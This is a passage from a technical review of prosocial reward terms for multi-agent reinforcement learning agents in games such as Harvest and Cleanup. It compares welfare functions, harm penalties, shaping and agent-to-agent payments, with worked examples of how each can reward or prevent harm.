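Equality reaches its maximum even though one agent has lost most of its payoff and the other has gained nothing. The formula also gives wrong results when fines push payoffs below zero. Two agents with payoffs of −4 and −8 get an equality score of 1.17, higher than a perfectly equal pair would get.

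Total payoff times equality, which Jaques and colleagues used as an additional check, is much safer. It equals a weighted sum of the payoffs in which poorer agents count for more. With five agents, the weights run from 0.2 for the richest to 1.8 for the poorest. Because every weight is positive, the score never rises merely because an agent has lost. It does rise if the richest agent loses 8 and the poorest gains 1, so a designer who objects to that exchange should also check the total payoff.

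The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Among McKee and colleagues' populations in HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the highest collective return, 1,553. But multiplying each group's average return by its average equality puts the altruists last of the eight kinds of population, at about 450. The selfish agents score 529, and the mixed populations with a mean target of 75° score highest, at 888.

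McKee and colleagues used the median return instead, which was 27.8 for mixed populations in HarvestPatch and 15.8 for uniform ones. The median is low when a few agents take almost everything. But it is 10 both for a group with payoffs of 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 and for one in which everybody gets 10, so it can't replace the lowest payoff.

Counts of what agents do help explain the payoffs. Guo and colleagues chose a measure of cooperation for each of their games, such as the number of river squares that agents clean in Clean Up or the number of apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. These measures can also give high scores to the wrong behaviour. A group that stops moving would score well because it leaves plenty of apples on the map, even though its members eat nothing. Some of the inequity-averse agents in the 2026 experiments stopped moving like this.

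### Comparing the agent with an idle or absent one

Other agents can earn high payoffs without a particular agent's help. To check whether it helped, a tester can rerun the same episodes with that agent replaced and compare what the others earn. One replacement should be an agent that does nothing. Another should be an agent trained without the prosocial term, because the difference in the others' payoffs between this agent and the original is the term's effect.

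In Cleanup, an agent that cleans should leave the others better off than an idle agent would. If it doesn't, its score on the prosocial term has brought them no benefit. In Harvest, an idle agent is a harder standard, because every apple it leaves uneaten helps the stock. Suppose the others earn 30 each alongside a selfish agent, 40 alongside an agent with the prosocial term and 45 alongside an idle one. The term has made the agent more considerate, although the others would do better if it never ate. If they earned only 25 alongside the agent with the term, the term would have left them worse off.

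Making an agent stand still and removing it from the game are different tests. An idle agent can still block a path or receive a fine, and the others still compare their payoffs with its payoff of zero. Guilty partners may work harder as a result, while envious partners gain nothing by attacking the idle agent. Removing the agent eliminates these effects but also changes the number of agents. Running both tests shows how much the partners react to the agent's payoff and how much to its actions.

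### Changing the game

Agents can look considerate because they have no easy way to do harm in the game. A tester can add one that doesn't look like a weapon, such as a lever that removes apples from a distant patch. Pressing it should bring the agent no apples. Since a trained agent can't know what a new lever does, the tester has to continue training after adding it.

A second lever that does nothing provides a baseline for how often agents press levers while exploring. If agents press the draining lever more often than this dummy, and mostly when the patch belongs to a richer agent, the term rewards levelling down. Deducting reward for each press then shows how much an agent will give up to drain the patch, which the tester can compare with the amount calculated from the formula. A third lever that adds apples to a poorer agent's patch shows whether the same agents also help when helping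 is equally easy.

The opposite change is to remove the fining beam. Removing it from trained agents shows whether their partners hold back only while someone can fine them. Training new agents without it shows whether the reward term can produce cooperation by itself. Envy in Harvest probably can't, because its benefits seem to have come from policing. Designers need to know this before using the agents where they can't punish anyone. If the beam stays, the results should include the number of hits, and tests for spite can show what triggers them.

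A further test is to give the agents unequal roles, because a term that compares payoffs may work only among identical agents. The tester can make apples worth less to some agents or give some a wider beam, as Demir and colleagues did. The draining lever should go to the poorer agents in some runs and to the richer ones in others, because a variance penalty can give even the richest agent a reason to press it.

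### Changing the partners

Agents that learn together can come to rely on one another's habits. Hughes and colleagues trained agents in fixed groups, so their results show how a reward term works among partners who have adapted to it. McKee and colleagues drew five agents from a population of 30 for each episode, and Wang and colleagues drew five from 50. Each agent therefore met many combinations of partners, but all those partners came from the same training process.

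Testing agents in random groups also reveals specialisation. McKee and colleagues report that specialists in uniform populations kept to their roles no matter how much the group around them changed. Suppose 6 of 30 agents only eat and the other 24 only clean. In about 30% of episodes, a random group of five will contain no eater, so the agents will clean the river but none will eat. The average over all episodes doesn't show this, so the tester should also report results for the worst groups.

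Guo and colleagues offer a faster form of training in which all agents share one network. It is convenient for a first look at a reward term, but an agent trained this way only meets copies of itself, never a selfish partner that could exploit it or a richer one that behaves differently. The final tests should use separately trained agents.

Melting Pot 2.0 offers a model for testing agents with strangers. It uses a set of trained background agents, kept apart from the agents under test until both are put into the same game, with no further learning. In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and meet a few newcomers, while in others they are the newcomers and have to fit in with an established group's habits.

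For a prosocial term, the strangers should include a selfish agent, an agent that always cooperates, one that punishes overharvesting and one that earns a lot without harming anyone. The selfish agent shows whether others can exploit the trained agents, and the harmless high earner shows whether the trained agents attack others for earning a lot. Melting Pot's standard measure is the average payoff of the agents under test, so an agent that did well by ruining strangers would pass. To test consideration, the tester has to change the scoring to record what the strangers earn and compare it with what they earn when an agent trained without the term takes the same place.

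## Redesigning the term so that harm does not pay

When a term fails the sign test, lowering its weight may only hide the problem, so changing the formula is safer. Earlier sections covered two such changes: rescaling payoffs and tying influence to the partner's gains. The repairs below are ordered roughly from simplest to most complicated, and most of the experiments on them date from 2018 to 2021.

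### Removing the envy term

Setting α to zero leaves only the guilt half of the Fehr–Schmidt formula:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − β/(N−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

An agent no longer gains when a richer agent loses, but it also loses nothing unless the other agent falls behind it. In Take apples, pressing the button would leave the poorer agent's total reward unchanged, so even a slight extrinsic benefit from pressing would make harm the better option. The agent also still gains by destroying its own payoff if β is too high.

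This repair also ends the policing that made envy useful in Harvest, where guilt alone brought only a small improvement. Keeping a little envy doesn't avoid the trade-off, because agents policed with the same fines. If α is too low to make a fine worthwhile, envy gives an agent no reason to police.

Guilty agents are also easier to exploit in larger groups. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a guilty agent defects against a defector, because guilt doesn't apply to a player who is behind. In a larger group, it can keep cooperating despite a free rider, because defecting would put it ahead of the other cooperators. In the four-player public goods game, a player with β = 0.95 and no envy keeps investing alongside one free rider, but an envy weight of 0.2 would stop it.

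### Welfare functions that rise with every payoff

A welfare function combines all the agents' payoffs into one number that measures how well the group is doing. If this number rises whenever any agent's payoff rises, the designer can add it to an agent's own payoff without rewarding harm for its own sake. The sum of the payoffs has this property but ignores how they are distributed.

A generalised Gini function favours the worst-off. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and multiplies each by a weight that depends on its rank:

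W = v₁ × lowest + v₂ × second lowest + … + v_N × highest, with v₁ > v₂ > … > v_N > 0

With two agents and weights of 2/3 on the lower payoff and 1/3 on the higher, payoffs of (10, 2) score 4.7. Destroying 8 of the richer agent's payoff leaves (2, 2), which scores 2.

Multiplying the payoffs together also favours the poor, because an extra apple raises the product most when it goes to the agent with the fewest. The product falls from 20 at (10, 2) to 4 at (2, 2). In practice, a designer would usually add up the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks outcomes the same way. The sum of logarithms belongs to a family called α-fair utility (this α is unrelated to envy), which runs from the plain sum to a function that depends almost entirely on the lowest payoff. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites learning methods from 2021 and 2023 that use it.

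The product works only if all payoffs are positive. Two agents with −4 and −8 have a product of 32, higher than the 20 for two agents with 10 and 2. At the start of an episode, when nobody has eaten, the product stays at zero until every agent has an apple. Adding a constant to each payoff avoids both problems, but a large constant makes the function less sensitive to inequality. If the designer adds 100, an extra apple for the agent with 2 increases the product by only about 8% more than one for the agent with 10.

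Logarithms also give rich agents little protection. Suppose that an agent with a payoff of 10 can gain 1 by destroying half of another agent's 100. If the sum of logarithms is added to the first agent's reward with a weight of 1, the other's loss lowers that reward by only 0.69, less than the agent gains. The incentive to harm comes from the agent's own payoff, and the added term is too weak to remove it.

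Weights that depend on payoffs instead of ranks need separate checking. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) lists a welfare function that weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income. If utility equals payoff and the weights change with it, each agent contributes exactly 1, so the total never changes. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 solves this and gives the harmonic mean, which falls from 3.3 to 2 when payoffs go from (10, 2) to (2, 2).

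A safe welfare function can still be hard to learn from. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) describes an experiment in which ten agents chased ghosts, and each agent grew larger and faster with every ghost it ate. Agents rewarded with the group's lowest payoff ate 18 ghosts in total, compared with 84 for agents that moved at random and 791 for selfish agents. The lowest payoff was almost always close to zero, so it gave the agents very little to learn from. Agents rewarded with the average payoff ate 527.

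A generalised Gini function with positive weights avoids the worst of this because every payoff affects it, but agents still receive credit for things they didn't do. The master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) cites work by Zimmer and colleagues on training separate agents to balance efficiency and equity. Their results suggest that agents find a fair division more easily if they first learn to look after their own interests.

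### Equality multiplied by output

Another option is to multiply a measure of equality by the total payoff, so that equal poverty scores badly. Zheng and colleagues used this objective to train a tax planner in a simulated economy. They define equality as

equality = 1 − Gini × N/(N−1)

This is the equality measure that Hughes and colleagues used, with an added factor of N/(N−1) so that it ranges from exactly 0, when one agent has everything, to 1.

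That factor changes what the objective rewards. With two agents, equality is 1 minus the gap divided by the total. Multiplying by the total gives

total − gap = 2 × lower payoff

Payoffs of (10, 2) and (2, 2) therefore both score 4, so destroying the richer agent's surplus doesn't change the score. In a larger group of N agents, the objective is a sum of payoffs weighted by rank, and the agent ranked k from the bottom has a weight of 2(N−k)/(N−1). For five agents, the weights are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The richest agent has a weight of zero in a group of any size, so reducing its payoff to that of the second richest doesn't change the objective.

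Without that factor, every weight is positive, as in the check that Jaques and colleagues used. A designer who wants the normalised version can get the same protection by adding a small multiple of the total payoff.

The zero weight did less damage in the tax simulation because the planner had no direct way to destroy income. It set tax rates, and the government shared the revenue equally among all agents. If the richest agent earns one more coin and pays a share t of it in tax, the objective rises by t, as long as the ranking stays the same. The planner therefore had a reason to keep top earners working, which is absent in a game without taxes.

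Zheng and colleagues report that the planner's trade-off between equality and output was 16% better than that of a leading tax formula from economics. Complete redistribution produced almost perfect equality but very low output, so it scored much worse. Workers learned to shift income between tax periods to reduce their tax, but the planner's schedule still did well. In a later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), the planner beat every alternative when trained on this objective, although one difference was not statistically significant. These results concern a planner that governs selfish workers, so they don't show how workers would treat each other if each were trained on the same objective.

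A more basic objection to all measures of equality is that equality is not the same as fairness. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls this a fundamental weakness. An agent that did all the cleaning and one that did none would score as perfectly equal if each ate ten apples.

### Fair-efficient and diminishing rewards

Jiang and Lu's own solution replaces the agent's extrinsic reward with a "fair-efficient" reward:

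(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is agent i's average reward per step so far, ū is the mean of uᵢ over all agents, and c is the most an agent can earn in one step. The numerator rewards the group's productivity, and the denominator penalises agent i for being above or below the mean. The small number ε, which Jiang and Lu set to 0.1, prevents division by zero.

If all agents maximise this reward over an unlimited time, they provably use every available resource and share the resources equally. The proof assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the resources it occupies, that anything one agent gives up can be used by another, and that no agent can destroy anything.

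If agents can destroy payoffs, the formula can reward them heavily for doing so. With average payoffs of 10 and 2, and without c, which only changes the scale, each agent gets 6/(0.1 + 0.67) = 7.8. If the poorer agent destroys 8 of the richer one's payoff, both get 2/0.1 = 20. The richer agent would gain just as much by destroying 8 of its own payoff.

The sign test misses this failure because it covers only small changes. Destroying 1 instead of 8 lowers the reward from 7.8 to 7.5. Destruction raises the reward only when it exceeds about 6.8. A designer should therefore also test the largest harmful moves the environment allows.

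The table applies the objectives above to destruction and to a wasteful transfer, in which the richer agent loses 3 and the poorer gains 1.

| Objective | Start: (10, 2) | Destruction: (2, 2) | Wasteful transfer: (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Rank-weighted sum (2/3, 1/3) | 4.7 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Product | 20 | 4 | 21 |
| Equality × total, normalised | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Equality × total, not normalised | 8 | 4 | 8 |
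| Fair-efficient reward (without c) | 7.8 | 20 | 10 |

Whether the transfer in the last column is acceptable is a question of values, and the designer answers it by choosing a function.

The fair-efficient reward did very well in games without destructive moves. Four agents shared one resource in a scheduling game, and ten agents played the ghost game. Inequality in the table is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the agents' payoffs divided by their mean.

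| Agents | Resource in use | Inequality, scheduling | Ghosts eaten | Inequality, ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 96% | 1.57 | 791 | 0.86 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 702 | 0.80 |
| Fair-efficient | 90% | 0.17 | 830 | 0.06 |
| Fair-efficient, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 251 | 0.06 |

Much of this success came from giving each agent a controller that switched between several policies, one of which collected as much extrinsic reward as possible. With a single policy, the agents were still fair but much less productive. The comparison with inequity aversion is also somewhat uneven, because Jiang and Lu copied the weights of 5 and 0.05 from Hughes and colleagues, but their printed formula compares agents' current rewards instead of smoothed ones.

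A simpler method reduces the value of extra reward to an agent that has recently collected a lot. *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on how much reward the agent itself has collected over the last few steps. In the recommended version, the factor is 1 until that total reaches a limit and 0 above it. In another version, the factor is −1 above the limit, so further rewards count as losses.

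The formula doesn't include other agents' payoffs, so it can't reward harm directly, and the designer doesn't need to measure them. Sun and colleagues tested it in two small games where some agents moved faster than others. The slower agents got more than before, while the faster ones kept part of their advantage. The total collected tends to fall, because new apples appear only after someone has eaten the old ones. When apples were scarce, the method had little effect, since the faster agents rarely reached the limit.

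Diminishing rewards make an agent leave things for others, which is the kind of restraint Harvest needs, but they give it no reason to clean the river in Cleanup. An agent that has reached its limit also gives up little reward by doing something harmful, although the term doesn't reward the harm.

### Penalising harm compared with doing nothing

A more direct repair is to penalise the agent only for making others worse off than they would have been without it:

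total reward = own payoff − w × Σ max(bⱼ − xⱼ, 0)

Here bⱼ is what agent j would have earned if the acting agent had done nothing. If the acting agent cuts another's payoff from 10 to 2, it receives a penalty of 8w, however rich the other was. The formula does not reward helping, so an agent that never cleans the river receives no penalty. The formula also discourages useful fines, unless bⱼ and xⱼ cover a long enough period to include the benefits of deterrence.

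Ordinary harvesting can count as harm too, because every apple an agent eats is one that others can't. The weight on harm therefore has to be high enough to deter serious harm but low enough to allow mild harm. Suppose an apple gives the agent that eats it a reward of 1. Eating one from a dense patch reduces the others' total reward by 0.5, while eating the last apple of a patch reduces it by 5. At any weight between 0.2 and 2, the agent does better to eat the apple from the dense patch and leave the last one.

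The designer cannot observe bⱼ directly and has to estimate it. In a simulation, the designer can copy the game, make the agent do nothing in the copy, and average the others' payoffs over several runs. Outside a simulation, the designer needs a learned estimate of the payoff each agent can expect from a given situation.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use such estimates but a simpler baseline. In their basic setting, the agent acts first and the others act after it has finished. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are, only a set of possible value functions (formulas for what someone could expect to earn from each situation) and their probabilities. When it finishes, it receives a weighted average of

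min(value of the final situation, value of the starting situation)

in addition to its own reward. Making the others worse off than at the start lowers this amount, while making them better off doesn't raise it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent may still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. They also point out that an agent facing a penalty at the end may avoid finishing at all. They prove that this can't happen if every step costs the agent something, later rewards count fully and some policy is sure to finish.

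Designers can also measure the do-nothing baseline over the whole episode or separately at each step. The choice affects which acts the penalty covers, as these made-up cases show. In each case, the partner expects 10 at the start.

| What happens | Penalised loss, start baseline | Penalised loss, idle for the whole episode | Penalised loss, idle for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raises the partner's payoff to 20, then destroys 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
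| The payoff would fall to 4 by itself, but the agent keeps it at 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent walks into a doorway and stays there, which cuts the payoff to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 or 0 |

The step-by-step baseline prevents an agent from using past help to offset later harm. But in the doorway, standing still is the same as doing nothing, so the agent can be penalised only for stepping there. If the estimate at that step doesn't account for the agent staying, the agent receives no penalty.

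In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a step-by-step baseline in small grid worlds. An agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step. It could smash vats in its way, and in some versions a person was trapped inside one. A separate penalty covered lasting damage to the surroundings but not losses to the person.

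In one version, the trapped person's vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. Agents with no added term smashed it and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, merely by taking the shortcut. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, because the agents learned to leave vats alone. A second term that rewarded agents for improving the situation of others raised the rate to 99.8%. When nobody was trapped, agents with both terms left 99.2% of the vats intact.

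A penalty based on the person's payoff would have neither discouraged nor rewarded the rescue. A designer who wants agents to help therefore also needs a positive term, such as a welfare function. The two terms conflict whenever helping one agent harms another, and the outcome then depends on their weights.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot make agents prosocial

Potential-based shaping looks like a safe way to add a prosocial term, because it can't change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 to speed up learning, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the theory to several agents in 2011. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for how promising each situation is, and adds this to the reward on each step:

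γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

As before, γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

γᵀ × Φ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation)

If the final potential is zero, every policy receives the same total addition to its reward, whatever the other agents do. Each agent's best responses therefore don't change, and neither do the equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

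If the potential in Take apples is minus the payoff gap, the agent earns a bonus when it presses the button and closes the gap, but this bonus only returns the reward it lost while the gap was opening. Shaping thus removes the incentive to destroy apples. For the same reason, shaping can't give a selfish agent a lasting incentive to clean the river, however high a potential the designer gives to clean water.

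Shaping can still affect what agents learn. In a stag hunt, it might help them find the better of the two stable outcomes. It could also help them discover how to clean if another term makes cleaning worthwhile.

The guarantee depends on the exact form of the shaping term. If an episode ends after 50 steps with a potential above zero, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps about 60% of that potential as extra reward. Sun and colleagues combined shaping with their diminishing factor in a hunting game, giving agents a bonus for approaching the prey and a penalty for moving away. Because the factor changes with an agent's recent rewards, the bonuses and penalties no longer have to cancel. This follows from the formula, and Sun and colleagues do not report any agent exploiting it.

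### Letting agents pay each other

A designer can replace the prosocial term with rewards that agents give one another. Each agent still maximises its own payoff, which now includes the rewards it receives. These rewards can change what other agents find worthwhile without making another agent's loss valuable in itself.

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest a beam that split a gift of 1 reward among the agents in its range. They compared a zero-sum rule, under which the giver lost what it gave, with two rules under which the gift came from a separate budget. That budget was either fixed at 40 per episode or grew by 1 for every two apples the giver collected.

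Only the zero-sum rule prevented the collapse that usually occurs partway through training, once agents are good at collecting apples but not at preserving them. Early in training, agents act at random, so they sometimes gave gifts by accident and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think this taught them to remove nearby agents with the time-out beam. By the time they needed the beam to limit harvesting, they were already good at using it. Generosity played little part, though the agents may also have used gifts to encourage restraint for a while. Gifting eventually fell towards zero under all three rules, because an agent does better by accepting gifts than by returning them.

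Budgets carry another risk, since they create reward from nothing. Ten agents with budgets of 40 could give each other a total reward of 400 in an episode without anyone eating an apple. Lupu and Precup warn that large budgets could draw agents away from the task.

An agent that treats giving as an ordinary action has trouble learning its value, because the recipient may change its behaviour only many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this with a method called LIO. Each agent has a second network that decides how much to pay each of the others for what they just did. Training adjusts this network in three steps:

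1. The agents play an episode and receive payments.
2. The recipients update their policies.
3. The agents play again, and each payer changes its payments in the direction that would raise its own extrinsic return in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made.

In Escape Room with two or three players, LIO agents came close to the best possible total, while ordinary learners got negative returns. In a small two-player Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other ate the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected more than inequity-averse agents and nearly as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward. *D3C* (2020) weakens the second result because it reports that ordinary learners also reached the maximum in this simplified Cleanup, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found.

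Learned payments can also support exploitation. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Recipients in these experiments can't refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

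In a thesis, Chelărescu tested whether letting agents reject incentives from others would prevent exploitation. Chelărescu counts an agent as exploited if its extrinsic return plus the incentives it receives is lower than what it would have earned as an independent learner. In a two-player Escape Room where the door gave a reward of only 1.1, independent learners stayed put and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for incentives and kept pulling it after the incentives stopped, so its return fell below zero while the other agent collected the reward at the door. When agents could reject incentives, the exploitation stopped, but so did the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0.

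The payer can lose as well. In Chelărescu's Cleanup experiment, the agent that cleaned ended with about 100, and the agent that collected apples and paid for the cleaning ended with −60. Independent learners earned about 5 each, so the group's total still rose from 10 to 40.

Payments can also harm someone outside the deal. If two agents compete for the same patch, one could gain by paying a third agent to fine its rival. LIO payments are never negative, so an agent can't use them to fine anyone directly, but nothing in the method stops it from paying another agent to do so. In the LIO experiments described here, agents had no way to fine each other.

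### Measuring the payoffs

All these repairs depend on how the designer measures payoffs. A welfare function that records an agent's payoff of 10 as 5 may favour the wrong agent, but harming that agent still lowers the score as long as the recorded payoff falls when the true one does. If the recorded payoff rises when the true one falls, the function can reward harm. For example, if a designer measures a partner's payoff by the number of apples delivered to its room, an agent could raise the score by delivering so many that they block the door. Even a product or a rank-weighted sum would then reward the agent for trapping its partner.

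Estimating payoffs from behaviour or from the agent's own experience adds another source of error. The agents that Tong and colleagues trained judged a trapped person's situation by imagining themselves in it. This worked because an agent that entered a vat also got stuck, so it had learned how bad it was to be trapped. An agent using the same method would misjudge someone whose needs differed from its own. If it never needed to eat, it would estimate no harm from taking a partner's last apple, and neither a do-nothing baseline nor a welfare function computed from its estimates would correct the mistake.
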